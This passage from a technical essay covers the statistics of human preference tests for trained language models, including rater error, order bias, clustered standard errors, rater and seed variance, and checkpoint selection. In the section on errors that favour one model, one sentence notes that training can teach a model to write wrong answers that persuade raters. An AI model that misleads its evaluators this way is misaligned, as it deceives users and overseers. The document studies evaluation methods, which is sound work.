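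Incremental training produces many pairs of responses that are close in quality, because the trained model starts as the baseline and a penalty keeps it from drifting far. Machine translation developers had the same problem earlier. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) studied 4,004 comparisons of translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 1,200 ratings. In the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, the median difference between systems ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and in most of them fewer than half of the comparisons found a significant difference.

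Close pairs also make it hard to tell careful raters from careless ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that when most pairs are close calls, the two groups' labels look statistically alike, so a developer needs many checks to tell the raters apart.

If error rates vary between pairs, 1/(2a − 1) is usually too low. Suppose raters always judge one half of the pairs correctly and guess on the other half. They agree on 75% of pairs, so the formula gives a multiplier of 2. But if the trained model's advantage is the same in both halves, the guessing halves the margin, so the true multiplier is 4.

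The win rate and q can even fall on opposite sides of 50%. For example, suppose the trained model is slightly better on 60% of prompts, where raters err 40% of the time, and much worse on the other 40%, where they err 10% of the time. It then wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% of comparisons. The raters' overall verdict may still be sensible, since a few serious failures can matter more than many slight improvements. But the win rate then depends on how clear the differences are as well as how often each model is better.

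A developer should therefore measure agreement on outputs from the two models in the test rather than reuse a figure from the training comparisons. The estimate needs a fair number of repeated labels. If two raters agree on 146 of 200 pairs, or 73%, the 95% interval for the agreement rate is about 66% to 79%, and the multiplier could be from 1.7 to 3.0.

### One label on many prompts, or three on fewer

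An obvious remedy for mistakes is to collect three labels on each pair and take the majority. The majority is wrong when at least two of the three raters are wrong, which has probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

At ε = 0.16 this is 0.069, less than half the error rate of a single label. For a model that is better on 55% of prompts, the test then needs about 1,050 prompts instead of 1,700. But labeling each prompt three times takes about 3,160 labels, 1.9 times as many as the single-label design uses.

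Under this model, labeling each pair once takes fewer labels in total than using the majority of three, whatever the error rate. The majority design needs three times as many labels when raters never err, and still needs about 1.33 times as many as they approach pure guessing. A second label on a pair can correct a mistake about that pair, but a label on a new prompt adds evidence about how the models compare elsewhere.

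At ε = 0.16, the majority design can still be cheaper, but only if preparing a prompt and its two outputs costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a label. This could happen when experts have to write the prompts, but rarely when a developer can sample them from user traffic.

Experiments on related tasks mostly favour spreading labels across more items over collecting more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each of n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested 15 budget settings on data with several votes per item. Spreading the budget did better than concentrating it in all 15 settings, and significantly better in 14.

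Whether it is better to collect more items or more ratings per item depends on the statistic, however. In simulations that compared two models' ratings with human ratings, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more items with fewer ratings each gave lower p-values when the statistic counted wins, as a win-rate test does. More ratings per item worked better for two statistics that measure the distance from human ratings.

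Concentrating labels on particular types of prompt seldom helps either. Lee proves that when all prompt types are similarly informative, no allocation does much better than labelling each type in proportion to its frequency.

Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs with enough labels, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% that the simple error model predicts. They still usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons, but they drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. A shared pool lets a developer measure agreement without collecting three labels for every comparison.

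### Mistakes and differences of taste

When raters disagree, often neither is wrong, but all of this assumes that one output is better and that a rater who chooses the other is mistaken. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair, and found that raters had clearly opposed preferences on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of these pairs to find out why. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to more than one reading. They identified errors in the outputs as a cause in only 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other.

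This is good evidence that taste matters, but weaker evidence of how much it matters. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, could assign several to one pair, and agreed only moderately with each other. Even when two people have a plausible reason to differ, either might choose differently if asked again.

Asking the same person twice is a better way to distinguish random error from settled taste. If all disagreement came from independent random errors, people would agree with their own earlier choices only as often as with another rater's, whereas if it all came from settled tastes, they would repeat every choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in only 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

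People repeated their first choice in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had called an answer "much" better, and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly" better. This fits the idea that close pairs are harder to judge, but with so few comparisons the difference is not statistically significant. Because each person judged different pairs, the study also cannot show how much of ordinary disagreement comes from taste. It does show that a substantial share of choices can be unstable even when people judge answers meant for themselves.

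Some choices may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes settled preferences from preferences constructed on the spot, answers given without any real opinion, and effects of how the question is asked. Repeating questions helps identify unstable answers, but it will not reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, since both may answer consistently.

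What the win rate means depends on whether annotators disagree because of error or taste. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the preference for a pair as the probability that a randomly chosen member of a population would prefer one output to the other. If 55% of people prefer the trained model's output and 45% prefer the baseline's, 55% is the correct answer. The disagreement has not shrunk a larger margin, so the multiplier does not apply.

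When opinion is split, the majority win rate estimates how often the trained model is the more popular choice, while the single-label win rate estimates how often a person prefers it. Suppose opinion on every prompt splits 55 to 45 in favour of the trained model. A majority of three raters chooses it 57% of the time, and this rises to 63% with 11 raters, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001. The majority win rate approaches 100% even though 45% of users would still rather have the baseline's output.

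Extra raters have a different effect when disagreement comes from random errors. A 55% win rate could also come from a model that is better on 57.4% of prompts, judged by raters who err 16% of the time. As the number of raters grows, the majority win rate then settles at 57.4%, not at the 100% it would reach if every prompt split 55 to 45. Raters would agree on 73% of pairs in the error case, but on only 50.5% if every prompt split 55 to 45. Agreement above 70% therefore shows that many pairs have a strong favourite, but it cannot show whether the minority on those pairs made a mistake or wanted something else.

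A developer who has several labels per pair and wants to know what individual users prefer should average the votes and treat each prompt as one observation. If the labels are checks of fact, where a dissenting vote is wrong, the majority vote is the better summary.

### Errors that favour one model

Random errors pull the win rate towards 50% but don't move it past 50%, so more labels can make up for them. Errors that favour one model are different. Let ε₁ be the probability that a rater wrongly rejects the trained model's output when it is better, and ε₀ the probability that a rater wrongly chooses it when it is worse. If the models are equally good, with each better on half the prompts, the trained model's win rate is

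p = ½(1 − ε₁) + ½ε₀ = ½ + (ε₀ − ε₁)/2

With ε₁ = 0.11 and ε₀ = 0.21, the average error rate is still 0.16, but the trained model wins 55% of comparisons without being any better. With 785 comparisons, the difference would be statistically significant 80% of the time, and more often with a larger sample. Training can create this imbalance by teaching a model to write wrong answers that persuade raters. The errors may also come from one rater whose habits affect many labels. In that case, adding raters helps, but collecting more labels from the same person does not.

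Inconsistent raters may err more in one direction than the other. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters from two datasets changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters' errors had been symmetrical, removing them should have changed the averages much less. The raters were judging harm, not comparing outputs, so the effect may not be the same size in preference comparisons.

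Order bias, a tendency to choose an output because of its position, is one source of lopsided error that a developer can fix. Suppose raters choose the first output regardless of content in a share λ of comparisons and judge normally in the rest. If the trained model always comes first, it wins λ + (1 − λ)p of the comparisons, where p is its win rate under normal judgement. With λ = 0.1, a model no better than the baseline wins 55%. If the order is random, the win rate becomes

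λ/2 + (1 − λ)p = ½ + (1 − λ)δ

Random order removes the advantage, but the position-based choices remain in the data as noise. They multiply the margin by 1 − λ and the number of labels needed by 1/(1 − λ)², which is 1.23 when λ = 0.1.

People seem to have little order bias in this kind of task. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second output almost exactly half the time when the order was randomised. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found a 5.1-point lean towards the second output, but stronger models may have written more of the second outputs. Even if position caused the entire lean, the test would need only about 11% more labels.

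Even if raters as a group choose the first and second response equally often, some could in principle favor the first while others favor the second. Showing some pairs again in reverse order checks for this. *PARIKSHA* (2024) did so for 10% of its comparisons, and human raters' verdicts were consistent over 90% of the time on average.

Model judges, language models that make comparisons in place of people, can be much more sensitive to order. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second output more than 60% of the time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When ties weren't allowed, they chose the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, in 24% to 53% of pairs.

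Strong order bias can hide most of a real preference even after randomisation. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives the example of a judge that automatically picks the first item 80% of the time and otherwise prefers one kind of text 90% of the time. With the order balanced, that text wins only 58% of comparisons. Its margin over an even split shrinks from 0.40 to 0.08, so detecting the preference takes 25 times as many labels.

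Randomising the order of the outputs keeps position bias from favouring either model on average, because position is then unrelated to which model wrote the output. It doesn't remove a bias towards long or confident outputs, because an output's length and tone are the same in either position. If the trained model writes longer answers than the baseline, annotators who like long answers will still tend to favour it.

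## Ratings that share a prompt or a rater

The sample-size formula treats every comparison as independent, but developers usually collect more than one comparison from each rater. A set of 1,000 comparisons might come from ten people who make 100 each. A rater who likes short answers will tend to choose them every time, so if the trained model writes shorter answers than the baseline, many of that rater's labels will reflect the same preference. Labels on the same prompt are also correlated, because all the raters see the same two outputs. Both kinds of correlation make the win rate less precise than the number of labels suggests, so a test that treats the labels as independent will find too many gains that do not exist.

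### The design effect

Labels that share a rater or a prompt form a cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two labels from the same cluster. Score a label 1 if the trained model wins and 0 if it loses, so that each label has variance σ² = p(1 − p), where p is the true win rate. Suppose there are k clusters of m labels, or n = km labels in all. The variance of one cluster's total is the sum of its m variances and of the m(m − 1) covariances between different labels, each equal to ρσ²:

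mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the clusters are independent of each other, the variance of the grand total is k times this. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the win rate:

Var(win rate) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the labels were independent, the variance of the mean would be σ²/n. The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the effective number, which is the number of independent labels that would give the same precision.

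For 1,000 labels from 10 raters with ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the labels are as informative as about 168 independent ones. Near a win rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.9 points instead of 1.6. An observed win rate of 55% has a p-value of about 0.2, compared with 0.002 if the clusters are ignored. If the two models are equal, a developer who ignores the clusters will find a significant difference about 42% of the time.

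Even a correlation of 0.05 implies noticeable differences between raters. If each rater's personal win rate is the share of all prompts on which that rater would choose the trained model, and these rates have a standard deviation of τ, then the correlation is ρ = τ²/[p(1 − p)]. With p near one half, ρ = 0.05 gives a τ of about 11 points, so roughly a third of raters would have personal rates below 39% or above 61%.

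Labels on the same prompt usually correlate much more strongly. When the models are evenly matched, the correlation is 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, so 73% agreement gives ρ = 0.46. But developers seldom collect more than a few labels per prompt. With three labels, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.46 = 1.92, far below the 5.95 for ten raters with a much weaker correlation. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that ignoring clusters can cause large errors even when correlations are very small, if the clusters are big enough.

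Large clusters are common in human evaluation. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech systems for Indian languages, each rater judged 150 sentences. If each rater had compared the same two systems on all 150, a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same rater would have given a design effect of 8.45. The design effect for any one pair of systems is smaller when a rater's labels are spread over several pairs.

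### Why more labels from the same raters stop helping

Substituting m = n/k into the variance formula separates it into two parts:

Var(win rate) = σ² × [ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/n]

More labels shrink only the second part. With a fixed set of k raters, the variance therefore cannot fall below σ²ρ/k, and the effective number of labels cannot exceed k/ρ. The table shows the effective number for ρ = 0.05.

| Raters | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | Unlimited labels |
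|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 168 | 196 | 200 |
| 50 | 513 | 913 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 833 | 2,899 | 4,000 |

With ten raters, another 9,000 labels add about as much information as 28 independent labels. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power takes the equivalent of 785 independent labels, which requires at least 40 raters, however many labels each one gives. The developer needs about 3,470 labels in total with 50 raters, but only about 1,230 with 100.

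The floor matters only if the developer wants to know about people beyond those ten. If only those ten editors will use the model, they are the whole population, and more labels keep improving the estimate. Most developers want to make the broader preference claim, and for that claim the sample size is ten.

### A study with seven readers

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how much this can change a result. It compared short stories by models trained to reason before answering with stories by models without that training. In one matchup, OpenAI's GPT-5 and its older GPT-4o each wrote a story for the same 20 premises. Seven undergraduates read all 20 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story, and had to choose one story from each pair.

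GPT-5 won 84 of the 140 votes, or 60.0%. If the votes were independent, this would be a statistically significant preference for GPT-5, with a sign-test p-value of about 0.02 and a 95% Wilson interval from 51.7% to 67.7%.

The seven readers varied widely, choosing GPT-5 in 30%, 50%, 55%, 55%, 60%, 80% and 90% of the pairs. If all seven had the same underlying rate, a spread this wide would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. The differences also persisted when the same readers judged another 20 pairs in which GPT-5 had a setting for longer reasoning. Their rates in the two matchups had a correlation of 0.79. The reader at 90% stayed at 90%, but the reader at 50% fell to 30%.

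### Clustered standard errors

The simplest correction is a clustered standard error, which uses the raters' totals to estimate how much the win rate would vary with other raters. First, for each rater, subtract the wins expected at the overall win rate from the actual wins. Then square these differences, add them up, and put the sum into

SE = (1/n) × √[ k/(k − 1) × Σ(w − p̂m)² ]

where w is the number of wins among a rater's m labels, p̂ is the overall win rate, and the sum runs over the k raters. The factor k/(k − 1) corrects for the fact that the raters' own data supplied p̂.

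At a rate of 60%, each reader would choose GPT-5 in 12 of 20 votes. The actual counts differed from 12 by −6, −2, −1, −1, 0, 4 and 6, and the squares of these differences add up to 94. The clustered standard error is 7.5 points, compared with 4.1 if the votes were independent. Squaring the ratio of the two errors gives a design effect of 3.3, which for 20 votes per reader implies a correlation of about 0.12 between votes by the same reader.

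Clustered standard errors work because labels that deviate in the same direction add up within a rater's total, while unrelated deviations mostly cancel. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the method as a sliding scale from the ordinary standard error, when labels within a cluster are uncorrelated, to counting each cluster as one observation, when they are perfectly correlated. Miller applied it to benchmarks in which several questions share a source. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. A correction factor borrowed from another test could therefore be far off, so developers have to calculate it from their own data.

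In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) checked how often confidence intervals contain the true value. In their simulations, only the cluster-robust intervals reached the intended 95% coverage. They also took 81,937 messages from 9,808 human-annotated conversations, hid some of the ratings and tried to estimate the true averages from the rest. For humour ratings, the clustered interval contained the true average, while the interval that assumed independence missed it. This is only one example on real data, but it agrees with the simulations.

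### Resampling whole raters

The bootstrap gives a similar answer without a formula for the standard error. The developer draws k raters at random, with replacement, from the k in the study, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes all of that rater's labels. The developer calculates the win rate for this sample and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the win rates form the interval, which runs from roughly 46% to 74% for the seven readers.

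Resampling single labels rather than whole clusters would break up the clusters and reproduce the interval that assumes independence. Resampling the wrong kind of cluster can be just as misleading. When the researchers resampled the 20 story pairs, GPT-5 had more than half the votes in at least 99.9% of draws. Every draw contained the same seven readers, so the draws showed only how the vote might vary with different stories.

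Resampling pairs made the preference look more certain than 140 independent votes would, since independent votes would put that share at about 99.2%. Every reader voted once on each pair, including the one who usually preferred GPT-4o and the one who nearly always preferred GPT-5. Because each pair had the same mix of readers, the pairs' totals varied less than they would have with randomly chosen readers.

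Researchers can legitimately resample only the items if they limit their claim to the raters they used. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of how people and language models revise beliefs about stories, had 2,415 items from 221 stories and three human evaluators. The paper resampled whole stories and stated that its intervals do not cover variation across a broader human population, which three evaluators could hardly have represented.

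### A model with reader and pair effects

Resampling readers ignores any correlation between votes on the same pair, and resampling pairs ignores the readers. A logistic model with crossed effects handles both. "Crossed" means that every reader can meet every pair, so neither grouping sits inside the other. The model for reader a's vote on pair i is

log[ P(GPT-5 wins) / P(GPT-4o wins) ] = β₀ + uᵢ + vₐ

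where β₀ is the overall preference, uᵢ shifts the odds for everyone who reads pair i, and vₐ shifts them for every pair that reader a judges. The model treats the u's and v's as draws from two normal distributions centred on zero. Fitting it means estimating β₀ and the two variances, and the uncertainty in β₀ then takes account of how much readers and pairs vary. Converting β₀ back to a probability gives the win rate for an average reader and an average pair.

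*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports an interval of 43.4% to 77.5% for how often readers prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4o. The interval includes both 50% and large preferences for GPT-5, so the study does not establish either that readers of this kind prefer GPT-5 or that they are indifferent. The estimated reader variance was 0.49. With that variance, if an average reader chooses GPT-5 60% of the time, a reader one standard deviation below average chooses it about 43% of the time, and a reader one standard deviation above average chooses it about 75% of the time.

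The same choice of method affected many of the study's results. In each of three matchups, readers compared the stories on overall preference and on five specific qualities, such as empathy, which gave 18 results. Resampling pairs produced intervals that excluded 50% for ten of the 18, while resampling readers and the crossed model each did so for five.

A crossed model needs a term for every grouping that matters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With an effect for subject only, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding an effect for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test. Without the question effect, the analysis lost the precision gained by giving every model the same questions. Leaving out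 an effect for each rater usually makes the standard error too small instead.

The crossed model also assumes that any two labels from the same rater are equally correlated. This would be false if, for example, a rater had a strong preference on creative prompts and none on factual ones. A clustered standard error does not require this assumption. Mandujano Reyes shows that the two methods agree when the assumption holds, so a large difference between their results is a sign that it does not.

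### More readers or more pairs

Crossed effects also show where a study should spend its next labels. If R readers each judge P pairs once, the variance of the win rate is

σ² × [ ρ_R/R + ρ_P/P + (1 − ρ_R − ρ_P)/(RP) ]

where ρ_R is the correlation between votes by the same reader and ρ_P the correlation between votes on the same pair. For overall preference, the researchers found ρ_P = 0.03 across the three matchups. With ρ_R = 0.12 from the readers' totals, the standard error for 7 readers and 20 pairs is 7.7 points. Doubling the number of pairs would lower it only to 7.1, whereas doubling the number of readers would lower it to 5.6. Both changes cost another 140 votes.

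The researchers estimated that one matchup could detect a margin of about 13 points with 80% power, but they accounted only for clustering by pair. Accounting for clustering by reader as well raises the detectable margin to about 22 points, so the true win rate would have to be around 72%. A developer who accounts only for clustering by prompt can overestimate a test's power just as badly.

### What goes wrong with few raters

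All three corrections estimate how much raters differ, and seven raters provide little information about that. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests based on clustered standard errors can reject the null hypothesis far too often in small samples. Sample size here means the number of clusters, which is seven even if the seven raters produce ten thousand labels.

One partial remedy is to replace the multiplier of 1.96 with the larger one from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error. For seven raters the multiplier is 2.45, which widens the clustered interval for GPT-5 from 45–75% to 42–78%, close to the crossed model's interval.

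The bootstrap has a similar weakness. Seven readers can form only 1,716 different panels, and the spread between those panels is too small on average because it lacks the k/(k − 1) correction. MacKinnon et al. and Zeng et al. both discuss an alternative, the wild cluster bootstrap. Its common form keeps every rater and randomly flips the sign of each rater's deviation from the value expected under the null hypothesis.

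For seven readers, a computer can try all 128 combinations of reversals. The readers' deviations from ten wins out of 20 were −4, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 and 8, for a total of 14. The total is at least that far from zero in 36 of the 128 combinations, so the p-value is 0.28. With five raters there are only 32 combinations, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, so the test could not reach the 5% level even if all five clearly preferred the trained model.

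The crossed model can fail less visibly, when its software returns a singular fit, in which the best estimate of a variance is exactly zero. The model then behaves as if that kind of clustering did not exist. Six of the 18 fits in the story study were singular, including the one for GPT-5 and GPT-4o, where the pair variance was zero. Mandujano Reyes got a singular fit from simulated data that contained weak clusters, so a zero estimate can mean that there were too few data to reveal the correlation. If the *rater* variance is estimated as zero in a small study, the developer should check the raters' individual win rates before trusting the narrow interval.

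None of these methods makes the raters representative. The researchers chose their seven readers from 70 applicants in the English and psychology departments of one university. The wide interval describes what other readers selected in the same way might prefer. Readers in general could differ from them, and we couldn't detect that from these votes.

### Why Chatbot Arena showed no inflation

Lee's results seem to contradict all this. For pairs of models on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), Lee compared ordinary standard errors with standard errors clustered by prompt. The median ratio was 1.000, and 99% of the ratios were below 1.001. Lee concluded that close models are hard to tell apart because the margins are small, not because judgements are correlated.

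Arena's users write their own prompts, which explains the result. Among pairs of models with at least 200 untied votes, more than 99.9% of prompts had a single vote on that pair, and only one prompt had two. With one vote per prompt (m = 1), the design effect 1 + (m − 1)ρ is 1 whatever the correlation. The check confirms that collecting one label on each new prompt adds no inflation from shared prompts, but it could not have detected a strong correlation between votes on the same prompt, because there were almost no such votes.

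It also did not group votes by the person who cast them, the grouping that mattered in the story study. Arena has many users, so clustering by user may well be mild, though a few very active users could change that. When clusters differ in size, the m in the design effect becomes Σm²/n, an average that gives large clusters more weight. Suppose 400 people cast one vote each on a pair of models and another person casts 100. Then Σm²/n is 20.8, and with ρ = 0.05 the design effect is 1.99, which roughly halves the effective number of votes.

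The lack of repeated prompts on Arena also weakens Lee's comparison with MT-Bench, a fixed set of prompts on which several people judged the same outputs. Lee found that win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena. But Arena has only one vote per prompt, so each prompt's win rate is either 0% or 100%. All the randomness in individual votes then counts as variation between prompts, and Lee's estimate of the variation within prompts is zero. Some of the difference between Arena and MT-Bench must come from the number of votes per prompt, so it is not good evidence that curated prompts give more consistent preferences.

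### A correlation across every label

Lee's paper also contains a table in which a tiny correlation has a drastic effect. It treats all the labels in a study as one cluster. To match n₀ independent labels, the study then needs

n = n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ)

Detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power takes n₀ = 1,051 independent labels. A correlation of 0.0001 raises the requirement to 1,174 labels. At 0.001, the denominator becomes negative and no number of labels is enough, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1,000. This is the earlier floor with k = 1.

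A correlation of 0.001 across all labels is equivalent to a random shift in the whole study's win rate, with a standard deviation of about 1.58 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point margin with 90% power requires a standard error of at most 1.54 points. Collecting more labels measures the shifted win rate more precisely but does not reduce the shift, so the test cannot reach 90% power however many labels it uses.

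At this correlation, power to detect the win rate would approach about 88% with unlimited labels, slightly short of the target. At a correlation of 0.01, it could not exceed about 17%.

These figures describe a worst case, as Lee says, not Arena itself. If the correlation of 0.001 existed only between labels by the same rater, 100 equally active raters would raise the limit from 1,000 effective labels to 100,000. A developer could also estimate how much raters differ by comparing them. When the correlation extends across every label, the whole study is a single cluster, and the developer has no other cluster to compare it with.

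### Shifts shared by a whole workforce

Something that affects all of a developer's raters at once would produce such a correlation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain could be one cause. Companies often hire raters through a few contractors, where people may share schedules, instructions and exposure to distressing material. The strain might change what many of them prefer, for example by making immediately comforting answers more attractive.

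They present this as a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent or abusive material, and little of it directly concerns people who compare model outputs. They also state that nobody has directly measured the correlation between raters in preference training. The 0.12 from the story study is not such a measurement, because it describes how alike one reader's votes are, not how alike different people become under shared conditions.

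To show how much precision could be lost, they use clusters of 200 raters who each give one label. If the correlation ρ within each cluster were 0.1, the design effect would be 20.9, and 1,000 raters would give about as much precision as 48 independent ones.

They distinguish this loss of precision from a shift in the average preference. If strain affects a fraction f of labels and changes the probability of choosing a certain kind of output by δ, the average preference moves by fδ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, it moves by 3 percentage points, whether or not the raters' labels are correlated. If the trained model wrote that kind of output more often than an equally good baseline, it could win up to 53% of comparisons. Like other errors that favour one model, this one would remain however many labels the developer collected. Clustered standard errors would not help, because they widen the interval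 without moving its centre.

Developers could test this hypothesis. If it is right, raters' preference for comforting answers should grow with their exposure to distressing material, and labels from different raters might change together after an event such as a new workload policy. If labels stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would be evidence against it. Outsiders usually cannot run these tests because public datasets seldom record who made each label or what that person had seen before.

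A developer who cannot measure such shifts can repeat the test with people who work elsewhere under different conditions. The InstructGPT study included a check of this kind, in which a second group of raters preferred the model at about the same rate as the first. But one company hired both groups for similar work, so they may share the conditions that cause the shifts. A large difference between two groups would be a warning, but because they are only two clusters, their agreement cannot show how much a third would differ.

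## Training seeds, choice of checkpoint and repeated looks at the data

The tests described so far assume a single finished model, chosen before anyone saw its results, and a number of comparisons fixed in advance. But developers often run a training method once and then claim that it works. They may test several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and report the best. They may also stop collecting labels as soon as the result looks good. In all three cases an ordinary p-value overstates the evidence.

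### What one run shows about a method

Because training depends partly on chance, the margin varies from run to run. A seed is the number that starts a run's random number generator. Write the margin of run j as

δⱼ = δ + uⱼ

where δ is the method's average margin over all the runs it could produce, and uⱼ is the deviation of this run, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. (τ here describes runs, not raters as before.) If a developer trains K models and collects n independent comparisons on each, the average observed margin has a variance of about

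τ²/K + 1/(4Kn)

Suppose one model wins 53% of 10,000 comparisons. The standard error for that model is 0.5 points, so the result is 6 standard errors above 50% and raters almost certainly prefer it. But if win rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation τ of 0.02, the standard error for the method is √(0.02² + 0.005²), or 2.06 points. The result is then only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, with a p-value of about 0.15. A million labels would reduce the standard error only to 2.00 points, because all the labels come from a single run, and a run is a cluster just as a rater is.

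Splitting the 10,000 labels among five runs would lower the standard error to 1.02 points but would require four more training runs. But a developer seldom knows τ and has to estimate it from the runs. Suppose five models win 51%, 52%, 54%, 55% and 58% of 2,000 comparisons each. The mean is 54% and the standard deviation is 2.7 points, so the standard error is 2.7/√5, or 1.2 points. With five runs, the multiplier from the t distribution is 2.78, which gives an interval from 50.6% to 57.4% and a p-value of 0.03. Pooling the labels as if they all came from one model would give a narrower interval, from 53% to 55%.

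The variance between the five win rates is 7.5 squared points. With 2,000 labels, sampling error in the comparisons accounts for 1.25 of that. The remaining 6.25 implies a τ of about 2.5 points.

### How much runs differ

Few studies have measured how much human win rates vary between runs. Most of the evidence is about scores on automatic tests after reinforcement learning, where the variation between runs ranges from a few tenths of a point to several points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and reported standard deviations across three runs of about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. *MLToolBench* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points for a 35-billion-parameter model trained to use tools in machine learning work. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve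 a smaller model, most standard deviations were between one and three points, but one was 6.9.

How much training runs vary can also depend on what is measured. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, and accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the runs, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that it tested. Yet in all three runs the model reasoned in the intended language, at nearly the same length.

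Three runs can reveal a problem but are too few to measure τ. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a model three times from each of two starting points and found standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points. A standard test of the apparent difference in stability gives a p-value of 0.06, and the 95% interval for the larger standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 6.8 points. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) treats the run, not the prompt, as the unit of analysis and estimates a τ of this kind only for experiments with at least eight runs.

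An effect can even change sign between training runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its reasoning after each of three training runs with the same reward. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and each was statistically significant for its own model. Their mean is about half a standard error from zero, so together they provide almost no evidence about the reward's usual effect.

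Preference training has produced both stable and unstable results. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used direct preference optimisation to improve a model's descriptions of internal representations in language models. Over five seeds, one quality score rose by 0.089 on average, and the gains had a standard deviation of only 0.010, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the improvement. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) repeated the summarisation experiment of Stiennon and colleagues on open models. A model judge preferred the best large model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, but two runs of the smallest model won less than 20% of the time, and some of their summaries had no spaces between words. A single τ describes such occasional collapses poorly, because most runs may be similar while a few fail badly.

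These figures are only a rough guide to τ for a human win rate. They include some sampling error from the tests, which makes runs look more different than they are. On the other hand, new seeds often repeat only the last stage of training. For example, the runs in *MLToolBench* all started from the same supervised model. In preference training, repeating only the reinforcement learning stage reuses the same training comparisons and reward model, so it misses any variation they cause.

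Researchers rely on one run mainly because training is expensive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model three times with their final recipe and found a margin of error of ±0.02 in the pass rate that the runs were approaching. They used this margin to judge variants of the recipe, which took up to 16,000 GPU-hours per run. They did their largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, only once. Borrowing a margin of error is much better than ignoring the variation, but it assumes that each variant is as stable as the original.

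*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, says a single seed is enough for measurements such as training speed, where repeated batches within the run show how much the number varies, but not as evidence for a 2-point gain in accuracy. If τ is 3 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two methods with 80% power takes about 36 runs of each.

### The best of several checkpoints

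If a developer saves ten checkpoints that are all exactly as good as the baseline and tests each on 500 separate comparisons, each observed win rate has a standard error of 2.24 percentage points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will show a win rate of about 53.4% on average.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false positive. In a two-sided 5% test, a model equal to the baseline has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one such gain is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

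| Equal checkpoints tested | Average win rate of the best | Chance of at least one significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 51.3% | 5% |
| 5 | 52.6% | 12% |
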